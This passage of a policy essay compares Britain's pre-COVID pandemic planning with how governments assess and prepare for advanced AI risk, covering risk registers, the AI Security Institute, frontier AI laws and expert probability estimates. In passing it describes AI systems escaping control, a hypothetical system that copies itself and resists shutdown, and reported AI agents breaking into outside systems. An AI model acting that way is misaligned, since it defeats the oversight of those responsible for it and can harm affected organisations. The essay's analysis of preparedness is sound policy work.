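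Northern Ireland complicates this explanation. Its health department warned in its 2018–19 register that health and social care services might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. That entry wasn't reassuring, but the department still did too little, and the Inquiry heard that it lacked the resources. So a candid entry about readiness doesn't guarantee action. It is also hard to show that the registers caused the general confidence in Britain's readiness, since the Global Health Security Index encouraged it too.

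Hallett wanted governments to publish the findings of every emergency exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. They would also report to their legislatures on preparedness at least every three years. These reports would give outsiders some evidence about readiness, which the national register does not contain. In June 2026 a speaker in the House of Commons still saw a gap between the government's machinery for assessing threats and its machinery for managing emergencies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th June 2026* (2026).

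This cause isn't specific to medicine, and it would carry over if ministers or the public assumed that the government had prepared for AI because official risk documents mention it. Classifying AI as a chronic risk might make this mistake easier, because an entry without a worst-case scenario or a list of capabilities gives readers even less to check.

### One scenario represents a whole class of risk

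Officials saved work by using influenza to represent all pandemics, but this implied to everyone who relied on the assessments that they did not need to prepare separately for another disease on the same scale.

Deirdre Hine, who in 2010 reviewed Britain's response to swine flu, was uneasy about worst-case scenarios because people could mistake them for predictions. A similar confusion may have slowed the response to COVID-19 in 2020. Mark Sedwill, formerly the country's most senior civil servant, said the government had focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

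The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland might have noticed the missing scenario, but they copied the UK government's method and repeated its mistake. Scottish officials produced their own assessment in 2018 largely by replacing the UK population figures with Scottish ones.

Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. A UK parliamentary report, which PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises, went further and urged the government to move from forecasting separate risks towards general resilience. Either approach would have had limits. Two of the Inquiry's experts, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. Hallett agreed, and acknowledged that false alarms have downsides too, but she criticised Britain for falling well short of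 what was reasonable.

The evidence for this cause is strong because the assessments contain the error. The cause would carry over to AI if planners chose one AI scenario and assumed that preparing for it would cover the rest. Influenza was an obvious choice because of its history, but no AI scenario has a comparable record. Planners might instead make the same mistake by choosing the AI harm that most resembles something they already plan for, such as a cyber attack.

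### Advisers share assumptions and nobody challenges them

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also blamed groupthink, which its *Report and Recommendations In Brief* defines as people in a group tending to think about the same things in the same way. Ministers often had no training in emergency planning. They heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to question the advice they got, while advisers lacked the freedom to dissent.

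Ministers could have heard another opinion. British scientists had recognised coronaviruses as a "clear and present danger", and Whitworth told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. This is the best evidence that the advisory system filtered out useful advice.

However, groupthink is easy to diagnose once a group has turned out to be wrong. People can also agree because they have looked at the same good evidence, and Hallett accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic danger. She concluded only "on balance" that groupthink was a systemic flaw, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. She also found that turnover among ministers and civil servants had erased much of the memory of past exercises. Turnover is a simpler explanation for some of the same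 failures, and it could affect how any long-running risk is handled.

To counter groupthink, she recommended regularly using "red teams", groups of outside experts in scientific, economic and social subjects who challenge official plans. In January 2025 the UK government replied that it had already brought more external challenge into its risk assessments.

Groupthink probably doesn't carry over to AI in the same form. AI experts disagree loudly and in public, so ministers will hear dissent whether or not their officials invite it. A minister who hears conflicting advice may choose whichever is most convenient. Groupthink would matter more if officials relied on a small circle of advisers with similar backgrounds.

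### Urgent work displaces preparation

In 2018 and 2019, the British government ran Operation Yellowhammer to prepare for a possible exit from the European Union without an agreement. Witnesses told the Inquiry that officials had paused several pandemic projects because the operation needed the resources, according to Zawya's *Brexit preparations hit UK's pandemic planning*. The operation also delayed follow-up work from Exercise Cygnus, and health officials in the devolved nations had to work on Brexit too.

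Brexit can only be part of the explanation, because the follow-up to Cygnus was already two years behind schedule by 2019, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. The no-deal planning made that delay worse.

Yellowhammer was itself preparation for an event that never happened, so the government was able to move people onto a hypothetical danger when that danger had a date and dominated politics. A pandemic had no date, and with a 3% chance every year, there was rarely a strong reason to do the work this year rather than next. This cause would carry over to AI if the warnings also came without dates and the officials responsible had other urgent work. Both seem likely.

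Hallett recommended a single Cabinet-level committee for serious emergencies, chaired by the head of government or a deputy. The UK government says it has set up a Cabinet committee for resilience. A powerful chair could protect long-term work from interruption, but would also decide what counts as urgent, and in 2019 would probably have chosen Brexit.

### Countries that prepared better

Political incentives can't fully explain why the warnings produced so little. South Korea and Taiwan also have elections, annual budgets and overworked ministers, but both entered 2020 better prepared than Britain or the US to test people and trace contacts, largely because of their experience with MERS and SARS.

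The list of such countries is shorter than COVID-19 death tolls suggest, because some countries kept deaths low by responding well. New Zealand owed much of its success to closing its border early. But South Korea and Taiwan still belong on the list, and they are a real problem for a strong version of premise 3.

The incentives Healy and Malhotra measured are averages, and a recent disaster can change them. In 2006, a year after Katrina, Californians voted by 64% to 36% to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. In Los Angeles County 67% were in favour, although most of the money would go elsewhere. This kind of concern can fade within a couple of years, as it did in New Orleans, but it doesn't have to. Taiwan was still well prepared 17 years after SARS.

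Governments may also be able to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the US Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the vote share in these counties shifted 1.9% further towards the Democrats, who held the presidency, than it did elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001. An earthquake struck near Seattle the same day, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

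Premise 3 therefore holds only as a tendency. Governments usually under-prepare for rare harms unless a recent disaster or a visible programme gives voters and officials a reason to care. The prediction about AI needs the same qualification. Its two sources of evidence also hardly overlap, since the study of voters covers American natural disasters and the Inquiry covers one pandemic in Britain.

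| Cause | Strength of evidence | Does it depend on anything specific to pandemics? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters reward relief more than prevention | strong for US natural disasters; no direct test for pandemics or AI | no |
| Preparedness decays between crises | moderate; several American cases, but no systematic count | partly, because masks and drugs expire |
| A register entry is mistaken for readiness | moderate; British documents and testimony | no |
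| One scenario represents a whole class of risk | strong for Britain | partly, because past pandemics made influenza the obvious choice |
| Advisers share assumptions | weak to moderate; the Inquiry found it "on balance" | no, but AI experts disagree more openly |
| Urgent work displaces preparation | moderate; testimony about work that was already late | no |

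## What governments have recorded about AI risk, and what they have done

Flaws in Britain's system for civil emergencies can weaken its preparation for AI only if the government handles AI through that system. Premise 4 assumes that it does. Since 2023 officials have covered AI in the same group of documents as pandemics, but they have assessed it by a different method. Governments have also taken most of their action on AI outside emergency planning.

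### AI in the British risk documents

In the foreword to the 2023 register, the UK government said AI was transforming the world and bringing "a number of risks". The Cabinet Office (2023) had just led what it called the most substantial review of the NSRA since the assessment began. As a result, officials limited the assessment to acute risks to make it easier for emergency planners to use. The separate process for chronic risks, including AI, took about two more years to produce a public document.

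In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the UK government judged that AI regulation around the world was incomplete and "highly likely failing to anticipate future developments".

The separate process led to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published on 8 July 2025, which covers 26 risks from climate change to plant pests. The four-page entry on AI is mainly about frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Officials listed these harms, among others:

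- unfair decisions caused by biased training data, and attackers who corrupt that data on purpose
- more convincing disinformation and fraud, and the production of child sexual abuse material
- cyber attacks by less skilled people, and possibly the design of biological weapons
- lost jobs, which would also reduce income tax receipts
- more power for a few large technology companies
- an arms race between countries that makes agreement on misuse harder

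The entry has no likelihood or impact score, because officials thought such scores worked less well for systemic, enduring risks. It also has no scenario in which AI systems act outside human control. The closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. Officials cited the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises governments, as an example of mitigation, along with a health service AI lab and a new laboratory for AI security research. They cautioned that the examples in the analysis might not represent current policy.

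The AI entry is a reasonable survey, but a planner could do little with it. It is too general to be badly wrong, as the MERS-like scenario of 2018 was, but that scenario was at least specific enough for people to dispute. Officials intend to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

Loss of control does appear in one government record. In his answer of 25 February 2026, Jarvis also told Parliament that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers the full range of AI risks to the country and includes loss-of-control scenarios. This counts as an official warning, but Jarvis did not describe the scenarios, say how likely they are or mention a plan for them. On 5 March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, added that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including the possibility that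 very rapid progress could transform society and national security.

A departmental register is a poor substitute for an entry in the national one, because hospitals, local authorities and utilities plan from the national assessment and presumably not from a list held by the science department. But if AI systems ever escape control, ministers will not be able to claim that nobody in government had thought of it, because the risk is on the department's register.

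The National Risk Register of 14 July 2026, which lists 95 risks, seems to have changed little on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which it linked to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. None of the additions it named is an AI risk in its own right. In its guide to the new edition, the UK government still classed AI as a chronic risk and said it was monitoring how AI affects the other risks. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published the same day, has one paragraph on AI, in which officials discuss the economy, jobs, cyber attacks and deepfakes and say they "continue to explore" the challenges.

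Officials have therefore treated AI mostly as part of a risk they already knew how to plan for, cyber attacks. This is sensible within limits, because criminals already use AI and the defences are fairly well understood. It resembles the influenza mistake only if people believe that a plan for cyber attacks also covers AI systems that nobody is directing.

There are good reasons to label AI a chronic risk. AI causes many kinds of harm, most of them gradual, and a single worst-case scenario would distract planners from the other harms. Making every hazard owner consider AI may also do more good than giving it one owner and one entry. But officials judge national readiness against worst-case scenarios, through an internal National Capabilities Assessment, which can easily miss a hazard that has no scenario.

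### Whether loss of control could have a scored entry

The NSRA reportedly excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The published method only partly matches this. The two-year window applies only to malicious risks, and the UK government's 2026 guide gives no minimum for the lowest likelihood band.

The two-year limit may come from an older method. In 2018 officials estimated the likelihood of the MERS-like outbreak over two years, although it was a natural hazard and would now be assessed over five. The Cabinet Office says its later review drew on the House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, which reported in December 2021.

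Even if the likelihood limit is real, it would exclude very little. The reported minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.005% over five years. The lowest band runs up to 0.2%, or roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, so a risk could be nearly 40 times as likely as the minimum and still score 1 for likelihood. Even an estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year for a catastrophic loss of control is about 0.5% over five years, which would score 2. The register already includes severe risks with low likelihood scores, such as a national power outage.

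The time limit is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an official thinks that loss of control is almost impossible for the next five years but fairly likely in the five after that. The official would have to give it the lowest score or leave it out, even if preparing for it would take several years. The chance of a pandemic is roughly the same every year, so a five-year estimate is also a decent guide to the following five years.

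It isn't clear which period would apply to AI either. Officials use two years for malicious risks because these can change quickly. An AI system might escape control without anyone intending harm, but the danger could change at least as fast. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, using two years would lower the score from 2 to 1.

Whether a risk counts as acute or chronic also depends partly on how officials describe it. Infectious disease is a constant problem for any society, but officials made part of it an acute risk by describing a single event, a pandemic. They could do the same with AI by describing, for example, a system that copies itself onto outside computers and resists being shut down.

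Researchers in Australia have come close to doing this. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how they applied the UK's risk assessment method to AI and asked 64 experts to assess five threats on a national scale. One was unreliable action by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The researchers concluded that general-purpose AI posed risks to national security and that existing measures were inadequate. The experts worked in AI and governance, so they may worry about AI more than most people do, and the Australian government did not produce the assessment. But the study is good evidence that the UK method can handle AI threats if someone describes them as events.

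Officials could also draw scenarios from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It plots 12 concrete scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and divides them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The chart uses economic impact to represent severity, but its scales from 0 to 100 are arbitrary, so it cannot be used to estimate damage. It could still help officials choose several different scenarios instead of relying on one, as pandemic planners relied on influenza.

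The Cabinet Office is reviewing how the NSRA works, partly so that officials can consider more than one scenario for a risk, and it plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. Considering more than one scenario would correct the flaw Hallett criticised most heavily, but it would help with assessing AI risks only if officials also decided that some of them belong in the NSRA.

### Warnings outside the registers

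The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has published a stronger warning about AI than any in the government's public risk registers. Its first AI scenarios date from 2023 but were not made public until April 2025. Departments used them to stress test policies, according to the new version, *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026.

The new version has five scenarios. In some, AI progress has slowed by 2030; in others it has continued at its current rate or accelerated sharply. The outcomes range from less disruption than people expected to strong economic growth with widespread job losses and severe risks. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* lists as a key finding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention".

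That finding is unusually useful for measuring the gap between warning and response because it includes what the government is supposed to do. But the Government Office for Science marked the report as "not a statement of government policy", so ministers can circulate it without accepting its conclusions. A scenario also explores what might happen without estimating how likely it is. For influenza, by contrast, officials put their gravest warning in the register itself, where every emergency planner could find it.

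The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 30 countries backed it and the UK's AI Security Institute published it, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The report describes growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks, and also discusses loss of control. Like the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's 2019 report, it is a borderline case of an official warning, because governments sponsored it but independent experts wrote it. The experts avoided recommending particular policies, which probably helped so many governments to support the report but also made it easier for them to do nothing afterwards.

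Some official warnings are narrower and more practical. Security agencies in the US, Australia, the UK, Canada and New Zealand jointly urged organisations to adopt AI agents carefully, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Their concerns included "behavioral misalignment" and agents that gradually acquire more access than they should have. The agencies strongly advised against giving agents unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. A similar but more limited Irish government document, the NCSC's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), covers the use of AI by public bodies. Unlike the British chronic risk entry, this kind of advice is something a manager can act on the same day, but it deals with the security of individual organisations, not a national emergency.

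A 2022 US law required the federal government to assess global catastrophic risks. The research organisation RAND produced the assessment in 2024, covering six hazards: AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The US has therefore assessed AI and pandemics in one official exercise, which Britain has not done in its scored assessments.

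A government can also publish a warning that is too mild, as British officials did with new diseases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still be needed. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents had autonomously broken into outside systems. Whether those break-ins were advanced enough to contradict the forecast is debatable, but an organisation that relied on it would have had little reason to prepare for such attacks.

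The agency has since become more alarmed. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched its 2026 annual review by warning of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He told leaders that they might one day have to explain that they "saw the warning signs, understood the risks and still didn't make the right choices", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. Horne was mostly talking about familiar weaknesses in computer systems that AI now lets attackers find and exploit faster. For this part of AI risk, the government has a clear warning, a responsible agency and a good idea of what to do.

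### What governments have done

Britain's main step was to create a specialist institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million, and became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Narayan told Parliament that the institute works with companies and the national security community to assess frontier AI. It can test some of the most dangerous systems before their public release. Pandemic preparedness had no close equivalent before 2020, because health agencies studied diseases that had already appeared.

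But it cannot order a company to withhold a model, and the government has not passed a law letting anyone else do so. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

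After the break-ins by AI agents, the government promised stronger protection against AI threats. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, it planned to:

- expand two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems
- consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill
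- prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems

Narayan told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also pointed out that the reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an incident. Her criticism seems fair, although the pilot schemes are more than a promise and the announcement is recent.

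The US government has moved quickly on AI in 2026, mainly through the executive branch. On 2 June the White House issued an order under which developers would give the federal government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* calls this access a requirement, but describes the wider framework as voluntary and says the order does not create a permit system. It adds that developers had to withdraw some new models for national security reasons. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TechTarget.

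Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still matter if customers or investors punish a company that breaks it, but a government that believed its own most serious warnings would presumably want more than a voluntary accord.

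Other jurisdictions have binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the Act, address loss of control. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

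These laws are evidence that governments do not simply ignore AI warnings. Lawmakers acted before any AI disaster on the scale of a pandemic, which is more than most governments did for new diseases. But the laws rely heavily on companies to assess their own models, and companies have lobbied over what the laws contain. The EU has also postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not cover the duties on the most capable models.

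Most of this activity aims to prevent the release or misuse of dangerous systems. Much less of it prepares countries for emergencies that happen anyway. British pandemic planning before 2020 had almost the opposite balance. Prevention is probably the right priority for AI, but countries could still respond to some AI emergencies. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital computers, somebody would need to know who could disconnect the computers and how to treat patients in the meantime.

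Britain's current pandemic planning is an example of serious emergency preparation. The Cabinet Office has run Exercise PEGASUS, the largest national pandemic exercise in British history, and published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. Officials now plan for all five routes of disease transmission. According to the Cabinet Office, about £1 billion of health protection measures support the strategy, and a new network of biosecurity centres will get £1.83 billion. All of this came after COVID-19, which fits the explanation that governments prepare best for disasters they have recently had.

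Premise 4 is therefore only partly true. The government handles the effect of AI on cyber attacks through its normal emergency system, so the weaknesses of that system plausibly apply there too. It has put loss of control in a departmental register, outside the system that assigns worst-case scenarios and checks readiness against them. The new institutes and laws might succeed or fail for reasons that had no counterpart in pandemic planning. The prediction of neglect still looks strong for emergency preparation, because AI has received less preparation than influenza did, and influenza received too little. The prediction is much weaker for regulation and testing, where governments have already taken steps that the pandemic record gave no reason to expect.

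The comparison is clearest for Britain, with pandemic influenza just before COVID-19 on one side and advanced AI in October 2026 on the other.

| | Pandemic influenza, 2019 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood score | about 3% a year for any pandemic, in a 2018 briefing | no public score |
| Scenario | 820,000 deaths | loss-of-control scenarios in a departmental register; five general scenarios for 2030 |
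| Plan | 2011 strategy, never updated | no public emergency plan for loss of control |
| Exercise | Cygnus in 2016, with most lessons unfinished | no known national exercise on loss of control |
| Budget | a large antiviral stockpile | a specialist institute, which began with £100 million |
| Law | a draft bill, never taken through Parliament | no frontier AI law; incident reporting under consideration |

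## How much credence the AI warnings deserve

The British government has never published a likelihood score for AI, and it could not calculate one the way it did for pandemics. The 3% in Matt Hancock's briefing came from counting three influenza pandemics in a century, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count. So premise 5, that official warnings about AI deserve about as much credence as the pandemic warnings did, lacks the kind of evidence that made the pandemic warnings credible.

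### Counting past epidemics

Three events are a weak basis for estimating a probability, and researchers have since used many more. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues compiled a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600. To compare a seventeenth-century plague with twentieth-century influenza, they measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic. They then fitted a single probability distribution to all the intensities, which let them estimate the chance of an extreme epidemic from the many smaller ones as well as the few enormous ones. They put the chance of a pandemic about as severe as COVID-19 at roughly 2% in any year.

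The register uses the chance over five years, so a 2% yearly chance becomes 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or 9.6%. That falls in the 5–25% band, which gives a likelihood score of 4, the same as the government's score for a pandemic. The 3% in Hancock's briefing also gives a 4. Marani and colleagues thought the yearly chance could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, as more diseases pass from animals to people. At 6% a year, the five-year chance would be 27% and the score would rise to 5.

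There is plenty of data for this kind of work. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* reports 1,185 epidemic events worldwide between 1990 and 2019, or about 40 a year. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* covers 2,500 years and grades 1,776 records by how serious the consequences were. The older records are surely patchy. Most epidemics are far too small to trouble a national government, but these small ones make the extrapolation possible.

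Statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that it will occur in the next one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that a naive use of the rule puts the chance of human extinction at around 1% at most, and contrasts this with the human-made routes to extinction that exist this century, including AI.

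If an event has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening in the next one at 1/(n + 2). For AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as a trial. If every year since researchers founded the field in 1956 counts, the chance of an AI catastrophe next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If only the years since GPT-4 came out in 2023 count, because earlier systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the chance is 1/5, or 20%. If the danger comes only from systems that nobody has built yet, there have been no trials and the rule gives 50%. No data can settle which way of counting is right, so the rule is not a real substitute for a base rate.

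### What experts estimate

Researchers have therefore asked people for their opinions. The most elaborate effort was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 and reported on in 2023. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, spent months giving estimates and trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few people in either group changed their estimates much. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the participants gave them before GPT-4 was released.

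The most recent large study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the danger.

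Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber attack and weapons design. The use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks came next at 21.0%. In the scenario with pragmatic efforts, both averages fell to 12%, and the average for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%. No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

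On the British scale, 21.5% over five years would score 4, the same as a pandemic. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 4.7% a year, more than twice Marani's figure for another COVID-19. But the bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. It could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths, or severe damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may choose a specialism because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. The 95% interval around the top figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how close it is to the truth.

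*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using three versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the most general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience, the median was about 50%. The audience had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, so this result is better evidence of who attends such events than of how dangerous AI is.

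| Group | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or severe disempowerment | no date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Nine "expert forecasters", 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
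| Delphi panel, late 2025 | over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The nine forecasters' figure comes from The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The estimates in the table differ partly because people were answering different questions. The tournament, for instance, defined a catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths, and estimates for 2030 on that definition ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. The extinction estimates of the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters and the most pessimistic quarter of AI experts were at least a hundredfold apart. Individual estimates vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher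 Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

The same survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which is a reason to discount some of the low estimates. Some of the high ones may be skewed too, because the people who know those ideas best are often those who were already worried. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

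Public debate in September 2026 was mostly about Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within ten years was more than 10%. He gave it after Jacob Coxon, his colleague at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable". The Irish Times, however, attributed a 10% figure to the researcher who resigned and gave the deadline as 2030. A 10% chance over four years means about two and a half times the yearly risk of a 10% chance over ten.

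None of these are official warnings, and the British government has not publicly put a number on the danger. A reader can therefore think Hubinger's 10% is absurd without disagreeing with anything the government has published.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case against using such probabilities. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

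Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but no past events are similar enough for forecasters to do the same for AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but we can't use these to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur even though nobody has observed one. Marani's use of small epidemics is similar, although the theory behind it is weaker. There is no such theory for the unknowns in AI, which are technical progress and how people govern it.

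That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Judgement can still be worth trusting if the forecaster has a good record, but they show that a record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probability is one in a million, that forecaster overstates the risk ten thousandfold. Yet on a standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which of the two was better, because their answers differ so rarely and by so little. Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections and wars, so we cannot use it to judge whether their estimate of 0.38% is right or far too high.

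They also suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to start forecasting it. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to guess high.

Their conclusion is about legitimacy as much as accuracy. A government that restricts what people may do has to be able to explain why, and "some experts feel it is about 10%" is a poor explanation. They favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

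Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and that predictions of extinction are too vague for that. This objection applies less to narrower warnings, since people can check, for example, whether AI agents have broken into outside computers.

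### Replies to the objection

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it either. He agreed that policies should do more good than harm if the risk is tiny, but thought the same should hold if it is large. This seems right, and it exposes a weak point in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their one-sidedness by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for a ban on open models, but it has little bearing on whether hospitals should have a plan for losing their computers.

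Another commenter raised a problem the essay had missed, which is that the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent one. A minister therefore cannot tell from a single probability what a policy would achieve. For an asteroid, the natural baseline is the chance of impact if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues partly addressed this by asking experts for two probabilities, one with extra precautions and one without. The difference between them is closer to what a minister needs, but it is still vague because each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" precautions would be.

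Before COVID-19, British ministers had nearly everything that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, including past pandemics to count, a yearly estimate and a one-sentence explanation. They still did not fully implement most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. So the lack of a base rate for AI cannot be the main reason to expect neglect, and a good estimate would not guarantee action. This supports the prediction that governments will do too little, but it does not support premise 5, because the numbers for AI are as doubtful as before.

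Governments also plan for some things that have never happened. British officials rate the risk of the whole national electricity system failing, although it never has. They can do so because engineers understand how a grid fails. AI lacks that sort of theory. Officials have a fair amount of both history and theory for AI-assisted cyber attacks, and the warnings about them deserve about as much credence as the pandemic warnings did. They have little of either for loss of control. The reasoning behind those warnings may be sound, but nobody can say precisely how likely the event is, so premise 5 fails for likelihood in the case that matters most.

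### Hindsight

After COVID-19, journalists and inquiries found plenty of earlier warnings. But a minister assessing a new warning needs to know what share of warnings lead to disasters, and looking back from disasters shows only what share of them had warnings. The two shares can be very different.

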